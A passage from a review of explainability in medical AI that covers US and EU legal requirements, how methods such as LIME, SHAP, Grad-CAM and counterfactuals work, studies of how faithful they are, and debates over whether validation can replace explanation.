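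Another pair of examples shows that the "basis" of a recommendation can be the evidence for the treatment rather than the program's own calculation. Both programs rank drugs by the results reported in a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out the studies that best match her patient. The program for depression drugs fails because it does neither. Evidence for a treatment is the kind of justification that MYCIN could not give for its rules.

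Even with good explanations, some programs fail the FDA's requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA classifies an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device, partly because it supports an urgent decision. Clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review when a decision is urgent, and the agency notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. The intensive care doctors in Toronto wanted explanations for such an alarm, but on the FDA's reasoning they might not have time to use them.

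The Act's fourth criterion also requires only that the software be *intended* to enable doctors to review a recommendation, not that they actually review it. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can work with the information, but it does not ask for evidence that doctors who receive it reject more wrong recommendations. A maker can therefore meet the criterion without anyone having measured whether doctors rely on the software appropriately.

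### The disclosure rules that are ending

A separate set of American rules covered information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs the program that certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that set new requirements for decision support in certified software (ONC, 2024).

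From January 2025, a developer whose certified software included a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the aim was to let clinicians assess whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

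This duty to inform did not include explaining individual outputs. A doctor could have learned that a sepsis alert performed poorly in patients over 80, but not why it had gone off for a particular patient.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, removes the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

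The objection about utility has some merit, since a list of 31 facts may not change what anyone does at the bedside. But the requirement had been in effect for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to show whether the list was useful. A hospital committee choosing between two tools also has more use for such facts than a doctor in the middle of a shift.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, hospitals that want this information will often have to ask for it in their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*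 (2026) advises providers to review their agreements. The FDA's fourth criterion is unaffected, so makers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to disclose much of the same information.

### What European law requires

The European "right to explanation" involves several provisions, though writers on medical AI often refer to it as one rule. The provisions differ in who receives information and what it is about. The first is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the others are in the AI Act of 2024.

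| Provision | Who receives the information | What it covers | Does it reach AI in medical devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person whose data the system uses | The logic behind a fully automated decision | Rarely, because a clinician usually decides |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organization that uses the system | How to interpret outputs and use them properly | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
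| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its abilities and limits, and how to override it | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision affects | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Only if the use is on a separate list |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

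The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce that result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to a court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

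The ruling creates a duty to explain individual results in a way the person can understand. But it would not help the woman with the cough, because her doctor makes the decision about antibiotics, so it isn't solely automated. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability equate using a black box with automated decision-making. Anyone who cites the GDPR as a reason clinicians must receive explanations makes this mistake.

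In an earlier credit case, decided in December 2023, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue that a clinical tool's output also counts as one if the doctor follows it every time. But both rulings concerned credit, and it is unclear how far they extend to medicine.

The AI Act classes AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that the hospital can interpret its outputs, and to supply instructions that cover, for example, accuracy, known risks and performance in particular groups. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to "correctly interpret" the output, stay alert to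 automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

Of these provisions, Article 14 comes closest to the prevailing view. Yet a doctor can interpret an output correctly without knowing what produced it. She can interpret the 80% correctly if she knows how often patients with that figure have pneumonia, and that the maker never tested the tool on children. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". The maker of the X-ray tool could plausibly comply with both articles by providing good documentation and no shading. Courts have yet to interpret either article.

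An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025, in a separate revision of the device rules, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

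Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects her. It covers only the uses listed in the third annex, which include deciding who is eligible for public health services and triaging emergency patients. A system is not covered just because it is a medical device. If a hospital moved a patient down the queue on a triage system's advice, she could ask for an explanation, but the woman with pneumonia probably could not.

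Neither American nor European law gives clinicians a general right to an explanation of each output. European law entitles only the people affected by a decision to an explanation of it, and only in some settings. The information owed to clinicians and hospitals is mostly about the system as a whole. The FDA's fourth criterion also calls for facts about the individual patient, but a maker can avoid it by accepting regulation of its software as a device.

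### Whether public justification requires more

Some philosophers think the law should require more than this. Jocelyn Maclure (2021) starts from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise political power owe citizens justifications that people with different moral and religious views could reasonably accept. Maclure argues that AI cannot meet this standard if nobody can explain it. He favors a strong requirement, under which only systems above some threshold of explicability would be available.

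Da Silva replies to him in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Da Silva thinks the argument could be read in two ways, and that neither reading supports a strong requirement.

It could mean that a decision is just only if someone knows how the AI reached it. Da Silva objects that nobody has precisely defined the understanding required, and that a regulator, a doctor and a patient would each need a different kind. Many benefits that supporters expect from explanations can also be achieved in other ways. For example, researchers have found biases in health-care AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain.

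It could also mean that the state owes citizens reasons for *permitting* AI in hospitals. Da Silva accepts this demand but says it has nothing to do with opacity, because a regulator can meet it by checking that a tool is accurate and safe and giving the public the results as its reasons. States already justify their approval of other technologies this way. He limits his defense to "at least lower risk" tools that have passed rigorous testing, and allows that explanation methods may have a place in a regulator's audits.

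The FDA is considering tests that would suit this position. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a "competency-based" approach, inspired by how clinicians are assessed. A device would first undergo benchmark tests in areas such as clinical knowledge and safe behavior, and its maker would then confirm the results with clinical evidence. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which sets no requirements.

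Da Silva's reply is convincing about whether a hospital may use the X-ray tool, but it depends on a regulator checking the tool. Because doctors can review the kidney program's recommendations themselves, the FDA does not review the program. If its maker replaced the guidelines with an opaque model and the law still exempted it, neither the doctor nor the FDA would be checking the result. For such software, his argument supports either keeping the fourth criterion or extending the FDA's oversight.

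Maclure's argument is stronger where an institution uses AI to ration care. Suppose a triage system puts a man near the back of the queue. Even an accurate system could treat him unfairly, because his place also depends on what its designers chose to favor, such as the chance of survival or the years a patient might gain. A regulator could defend that choice in public without explaining the model's inner workings. But the man may also want to know whether the hospital applied that choice properly to him, which requires some account of his own case.

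## How explanation methods work and whether they describe the model, 2016 to 2026

The FDA and the EU both let makers decide whether and how to explain an individual output. In radiology, post-hoc methods dominate, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for clinicians. Computer scientists introduced several of the best-known methods in 2016 and 2017 and soon began testing whether the explanations match what a model computes. The results vary considerably between methods, and sometimes between tests of the same method.

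### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. It changes the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. For the X-ray of the 70-year-old woman, the steps would be:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
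2. Make thousands of copies, each with a different random set of patches grayed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its probability of pneumonia.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Find the formula that best predicts those probabilities from a small number of patches.

The formula has this form:

probability ≈ baseline + w₁ × (patch 1 visible) + w₂ × (patch 2 visible) + ...

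Each bracket is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is gray. A patch with a weight of 0.3 therefore adds about 30 percentage points, and LIME highlights the patches with the largest positive weights. The method also works on written records. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

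The formula is meant to match the model only on inputs close to the patient's own, so the next patient may get a very different one. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no explanation can be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. If the model behaves in complicated ways even near one patient's inputs, no short formula will fit well, and they suggest telling the user how good the fit is.

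"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on models simple enough that the right explanation was known. The models judged whether book and DVD reviews were positive, using at most ten words per review, and LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. Researchers don't know the right explanation for a deep network that reads X-rays, so they can't check LIME's results the same way. Those results can also change with LIME's settings, such as the number of altered copies of the image it uses. And an X-ray with half its area grayed out is unlike anything the network learned from, so the network's output for it may reveal little about how it handles real images.

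### Dividing the risk between features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a different method, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are facts about the patient, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

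Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate, using her heart rate and her lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk is 10% with neither value, 30% with lactate alone, 20% with heart rate alone, and 60% with both. Together the two values raise the predicted risk by 50 percentage points, but each one's share depends on which the model receives first.

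| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Heart rate first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, so lactate receives 30 points and heart rate 20. Twenty features have more than a million combinations to check, so software usually estimates the values.

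Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only explanations built by adding up separate feature contributions that meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, and a missing feature must receive zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its contribution must not fall. These conditions are about dividing the output fairly among the features, and meeting them does not make the numbers easy to interpret.

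Most models can't run with a value missing, so to find the risk "with lactate alone", the software typically fills in heart rates from other patients and averages the model's predictions. If it ignores how the two measurements are related, it may combine this patient's lactate with heart rates that seldom occur alongside it. The contributions then depend partly on the model's predictions for unrealistic cases. Cinà and colleagues report that people can exploit SHAP in attacks, and they repeat advice to keep such cases out of the calculation.

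The division also hides how the features work together. A second model might give 40% with lactate alone and 30% with heart rate alone but, like the first, 10% with neither and 60% with both. Its Shapley values are also 30 and 20. If the nurse finds that the heart-rate sensor was loose and discards the reading, subtracting 20 points from 60% gives 40%, which is correct for the second model. The first model's estimate falls to 30%, because much of its 60% came from the combination. A doctor who sees only "lactate 30, heart rate 20" can't tell which model she has.

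The numbers don't measure cause either. A drug that lowered the patient's lactate wouldn't necessarily reduce her risk by the 30 points attributed to lactate. Her lactate may be high because an infection is damaging her circulation, and the drug wouldn't treat the infection. Slowing her heart could harm her if it is beating fast to maintain her blood pressure. Cinà and colleagues stress that explanations of this kind show how a model behaves, and have a causal meaning only if the model is causal. For example, a faithful SHAP explanation in the pneumonia case would have listed asthma as lowering the risk of death.

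### Heat maps and counterfactuals

The red shading on the X-ray is a heat map, also known as a saliency map. Most heat-map methods use the inside of the network. The simplest calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for pneumonia would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Other methods try to make the picture clearer:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added.
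- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network.
- Grad-CAM stops tracing at a late layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of patterns, and colors the parts of the grid that raised the score.

Grad-CAM's maps are smooth patches of color like the one in the example, and it is among the most common methods in radiology.

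A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, developed the idea for automated decisions under the GDPR. A sepsis alarm, for example, might come with a message that it would not have gone off if the patient's lactate had been 2 instead of 4. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the lower value, which makes fidelity easier to test than with a heat map. But a lower heart rate might also have prevented the alarm, so the software has to select which change to report. The message also describes only what would have changed the alarm, not whether lowering the patient's lactate would make her safer.

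For an image, the software has to produce a new picture. The 2026 guide gives the example of a high-risk mammogram redrawn with a smaller or smoother lesion so that the model rates it low-risk. Such a picture is useful only if it is realistic. If the software also altered the surrounding tissue, the radiologist might wrongly attribute the new rating to the change in the lesion.

### Scrambling the network

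If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used networks that classify ordinary photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made a new map at each stage. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same even after all the learned weights were gone. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, although the map had changed almost at once in which pixels it showed as counting for or against the answer. Someone judging the map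 by eye could easily have missed that change.

For the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as though the network had recognized it. Adebayo and colleagues use a medical example to explain the problem. If researchers assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

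The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. Such maps look convincing because outlines often coincide with the object of interest.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a map can change with the network and still describe it badly. But whether a method fails also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network had learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map had to highlight different things for each. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this test.

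In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the scrambling test to chest X-rays. They tested eight methods on 10,675 images from a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network differed from the original map at least as much as maps of two different images usually did. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on both.

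These results don't support a general list of good and bad methods. A maker would have to test its chosen method with its own network and images, and few researchers in radiology have done so. The 2026 guide cites a count of 490 deep learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one formally measured its quality.

Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a non-medical image classifier designed to be interpretable, and found that HiT's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized. But medicine has no agreed measure of explanation quality, which the 2026 guide calls one of the field's most pressing unsolved problems. Two companies can therefore both advertise explainable products without giving a hospital any way to compare the explanations.

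### When a map matches the radiologist's marking

Many medical studies instead check whether a heat map highlights the area that a radiologist would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for seven methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference markings, and three others marked the same images so the researchers could see how closely radiologists agree. The main comparison used only images on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

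Grad-CAM generally did best, but still worse than the second group of radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the study, the most intense point on its map fell inside the reference marking 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. For lung lesions the gap was 66%. The maps were least accurate for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. But for two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped with the reference markings better than the radiologists' markings did. The study appeared in a journal that October, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the result as a sign that heat maps may not be ready for clinical use.

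The results for other scans range widely. In a mammography study described in the 2026 guide, the most intense point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked lesion only 41% of the time. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% on 912 CT images. The developers were testing their own system, but their result shows that agreement is not always poor.

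Agreement with a radiologist is a test of plausibility, though, and a plausible map may be unfaithful. Saporta and colleagues' network was very good at detecting medical devices, such as tubes, in X-rays (AUC 0.969), but the most intense point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the network was using something else in the picture or the map did not accurately show what the network used, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which.

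Arun and colleagues' results show that a map can also match radiologists' markings without revealing anything about the network. XRAI, which highlights whole regions, matched the markings best of the eight methods. For pneumonia it scored 0.519, where 1 would mean highlighting every marked pixel and no others. But XRAI failed the scrambling test on both sets of X-rays, because its maps stayed similar after the network's learned weights were scrambled. The researchers also averaged the boxes that radiologists had drawn around pneumonia in earlier patients and used the result for every new patient. This average box scored 0.465, better than the other seven methods, although it used no information about the new patient. It could score this well because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places.

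| Method | Scrambling test on photographs, Adebayo and colleagues | Scrambling test on chest X-rays, Arun and colleagues | Match with pneumonia markings, Arun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Worse than the average box |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Worse than the average box |
| XRAI | Not tested | Failed | Better than the average box |

A map can also highlight the right area when the network relied on the wrong feature within it. According to the 2026 guide, some networks that detect pneumothorax rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat it. A drain often lies near the trapped air, so a map of that area could satisfy a radiologist even if the network had responded only to the tube. The network would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

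Some comparisons use an even rougher standard. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* includes a measure of how much each map overlaps with the outline of the lungs. This can expose a network that relies on the edge of the image, but a map can score high and still highlight the wrong part of the lung.

### Several explanations of one prediction

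Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, even when every calculation is correct. In the model with lactate and heart rate, removing lactate from the full record lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, so lactate appears to contribute 40 percentage points. Adding lactate to an empty record raises the risk from 10% to 30%, a contribution of 20 points. SHAP averages the two and gives 30. Each figure measures something different, but a doctor who sees only "importance of lactate" on a screen can't tell which one it is.

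Differences between methods can also change how inputs rank in importance. If two laboratory tests carry the same information, removing either one does not change the model's output, because the model still has the other. A method based on removing one input at a time would therefore assign both tests zero importance, while SHAP would divide the importance between them.

The 2026 guide warns that methods disagree more often than clinicians expect, but gives no rate. It treats small differences as normal. If one map highlights a lung mass and another the edge of the image, the guide recommends checking the validation data and raising the matter with the vendor. It would be a mistake for the radiologist to choose the map that fits her own impression, because she would be using her opinion to select the evidence for it.

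Maps from a single method may also vary between networks that do the same job. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared their maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the most consistent method scored 0.64 and the least consistent 0.18. Two equally accurate networks can use different parts of an image, so some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks. But a software update could change the shading on an X-ray without changing the diagnosis, and the doctor would not know why.

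### Looking for faults in a whole model

Developers can look through explanations of many cases for signs that a model relies on something it shouldn't, then run further tests to check. This use depends less on any single explanation being right.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57% of the time on religious and atheist websites. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A version trained on cleaned-up posts was right 89% of the time on the original collection and 69% of the time on the websites. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking this better program from the explanations,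 even though it had the lower score on the original test.

In a better-known experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and then showed the same pictures again with explanations. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment didn't include a good model, so it doesn't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a model that deserved it. Snow is also easier to recognize in a photograph than many misleading cues are in a medical image.

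In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations helped them find that the networks relied on shortcuts, features that accompany a diagnosis in the training images without being signs of the disease. The 2026 guide lists traces of portable X-ray machines and of particular hospitals' equipment among the shortcuts used by networks for COVID-19 and pneumonia. The Mount Sinai model had relied on the same kind of cue.

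If heat maps highlight a hospital's label on several X-rays, an auditor can test whether the network relies on it by blanking out the label and running the network again, or by trying images from another hospital. The maps don't have to be completely trustworthy, because they only have to suggest where to look. But a poor method can still miss a fault if its maps highlight the lungs whatever the network has learned, since the auditor will then see nothing suspicious in a network that relies on the label.

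Some explanation methods are useful to developers because they describe a model's behavior across many cases. With TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for example, researchers can check whether a cancer model responds to the spiky edges that radiologists associate with malignant lumps. They collect images with and without spiky edges and find how the network's internal numbers differ between the two groups. They then measure the share of cases in which shifting those numbers toward the spiky-edged group raises the cancer score. Developers can learn from this what kind of feature the network uses, which a heat map cannot show.

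### Judging one patient's output

A doctor reading an X-ray usually can't cover parts of the image and run the network again to see how the prediction changes. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can help people understand a model in general but give false reassurance about a single output. A heat map doesn't show why the model made its prediction, so the reader fills in the reason with her own assumptions. For example, the highlighted part of a lung might contain a cloudy patch, but also ribs, blood vessels and perhaps the wire of a heart monitor. The doctor knows that the cloudy patch would suggest pneumonia, so she assumes that the model used it too.

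Whether the shading helps the doctor depends on how often it also looks sensible when the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool reports pneumonia in 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the shading looks sensible for 72 of the 80 correct reports and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, then 72 of the 90 reports with sensible shading are correct. That is still 80%, so the shading makes the doctor more certain without giving her any evidence that the report is correct. If the shading looked sensible for only 8 of the 20 wrong reports, the figure would rise to 90%, and the shading would help her judge which reports to trust. Saporta and colleagues' main analysis compared maps with radiologists' markings only on correctly diagnosed images, so it can't show which of these situations a hospital is in.

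Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps matched the markings better when the network was more confident. A map that highlights an odd place may therefore be a weak warning sign, though the network's probability might give much of the same warning. Studies of users give some support to the worry about reassurance. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations of this kind were more often associated with better opinions of a system than with a clear effect on decisions.

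Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap is mostly a problem with images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a reader has to guess which pattern mattered, whereas the entries in a patient's record already have meanings. If an explanation lists blood sugar and body mass index as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can consider whether they are sensible. The doctor can also notice that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying. Cinà and colleagues add that doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and an explanation would be only one more piece of information.

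This answers the part of the objection about not knowing which inputs the model received. The doctor still has to trust that the list is faithful to the model, and the lactate and heart rate example shows that a numerically correct list can still mislead her about what would happen if one value were wrong. She may also invent a medical reason why blood sugar matters when the model has only learned which patients get tested. The reply is strongest for gross errors, such as a mistyped weight that appears at the top of the list.

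Cinà and colleagues accept that current methods can give wrong explanations and that users tend to favor explanations that confirm their beliefs. They reply that researchers also misuse significance tests, and nobody takes this as a reason to abandon statistics. They want better training and better methods, and would choose a simple, readable model whenever possible. They also think doctors could report strange explanations to those responsible for a system, who could then look for a wider fault. These reports would contribute to the kind of audit that Ghassemi and colleagues accept, provided that someone at the hospital or the company follows them up.

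A broader objection is that better methods can't solve the problem. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a post-hoc explanation has to differ from the model it explains, because if it matched the model completely and people could understand it, the model would not be a black box. They conclude that every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, although they accept that these tools are useful for debugging. The argument proves that a post-hoc explanation leaves something out, but what the explanation includes can still be accurate. For example, a counterfactual is accurate if someone has checked it by running the model again. Whether the missing part matters depends on the decision.

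Afroogh and colleagues would prefer that developers test outputs directly or build models that need no separate explanation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model of the second kind, which once seemed out of reach for images. The model analyzes each X-ray patch by patch and is designed to be interpretable on its own. Its average AUC was 0.907 across ten findings, compared with 0.908 for a standard black-box network, and 0.902 across all 14 findings, compared with 0.911. A heat map taken from the model's own calculation avoids much of the doubt about whether it reflects how the model works, but like any heat map, it shows only which parts of the image the model relied on.

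## Whether validation can replace explanation, 2019 to 2026

Hospitals use many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Since 2019 several philosophers and physicians have argued that clinicians may likewise rely on AI outputs they cannot explain if careful tests have shown that the tool works. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations of single outputs give false reassurance and want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation instead. If they are right, the prevailing view could drop its claims about explanations and keep its claim about valid predictions.

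### London's argument

Alex John London, the philosopher who puts accuracy first, published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. It has three premises:

1. Doctors use many treatments without knowing how they work.
2. They are right to do so when careful testing shows that the treatments help patients.
3. AI tools should have to meet the same standard as other medical technology.

It follows that a doctor may use a well-tested black box.

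The first premise is hard to dispute. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives the usual examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

To support the second premise, London cites convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. In a passage Blackman and Veerapen quote, he says surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

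London also thinks insisting on explanations does harm. Suppose one X-ray tool finds 95 of every 100 cases of pneumonia, and a simpler one that doctors can follow finds 90. A hospital that picks the simpler tool will miss five more cases in every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that patients gain something worth the extra missed cases.

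Some of his critics deny that statistics are enough. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a theory by the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a claim about causes needs two kinds of evidence: a statistical connection and a plausible mechanism. This requirement is a bigger problem for AI than for lithium because of how each is tested. A randomized trial compares similar patients who did and didn't get a drug, so it is good evidence of cause even if the mechanism is obscure. Validation of an X-ray tool usually just compares its outputs with known diagnoses.

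That difference also affects the third premise. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, but an accuracy test measures how often a tool is right. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) noted that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The paper called for regulators to put more emphasis on well-designed trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. London's own comparison supports this, because if AI tools should meet the standard that justifies prescribing lithium, an accuracy score isn't enough.

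### Whether a model is like a drug

Blackman and Veerapen quote two direct replies to the comparison with drugs. Grote (2023) replies that a drug's effects usually carry over to new settings better than a model's performance, which may drop even in another hospital in the same city. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, trace one such failure to how the model was trained. Google trained its system for detecting diabetic eye disease on sharp, well-lit, perfectly centered pictures, and it was about 90% accurate on them. Many pictures from real clinics were blurry or off center, and the system became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

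The nurses noticed this failure without an explanation method, because they could see that the system wasn't reading their images. A trial run in one clinic would probably have revealed it in advance. Blackman and Veerapen argue more generally that whether a model will work in a new place depends on the quality of the model and its training data, which a hospital can judge if the developer is open about them. They add that an explainable model can also fail in a new place while its explanations sound sensible.

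People can also understand how a device works and still miss a serious fault. A pulse oximeter shines light through a patient's finger to estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Theunissen and Browning recount that its developers tested it in a mostly white community. A study published in late 2020, when the device was already in wide use, measured its accuracy and found that it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin, who could therefore be sicker than they appeared.

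Performance can also change over time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate quickly, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had all changed, and Theunissen and Browning think hospitals should no longer have relied on the tool without testing it. Grote's reply therefore shows that validation has to be local and repeated, not that doctors need explanations, though a strange explanation might give an early warning between tests.

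The other reply, Chan's (2023) objection about lithium, is harder to answer. London's examples are all treatments whose action on the body is poorly understood, but the doctor still knows why she chose the treatment for her patient. With a black box, she doesn't know why this particular patient got this result.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would compare him with the people in a drug trial. This works for Chan's own examples, age and ethnicity, but less well for the woman whose X-ray shows a scar from an old operation. Even if the training data included many women of her age, her doctor can't tell whether the scar raised the tool's estimate to 80%.

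Human reasoning is partly hidden too. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote Zerilli and colleagues, who say that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterward. A doctor's account of why she chose lithium may therefore be partly invented. But a colleague can ask her whether she noticed the kidney results, and she can look again and change her mind, whereas most black boxes allow nothing comparable.

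### Trust in a reliable process

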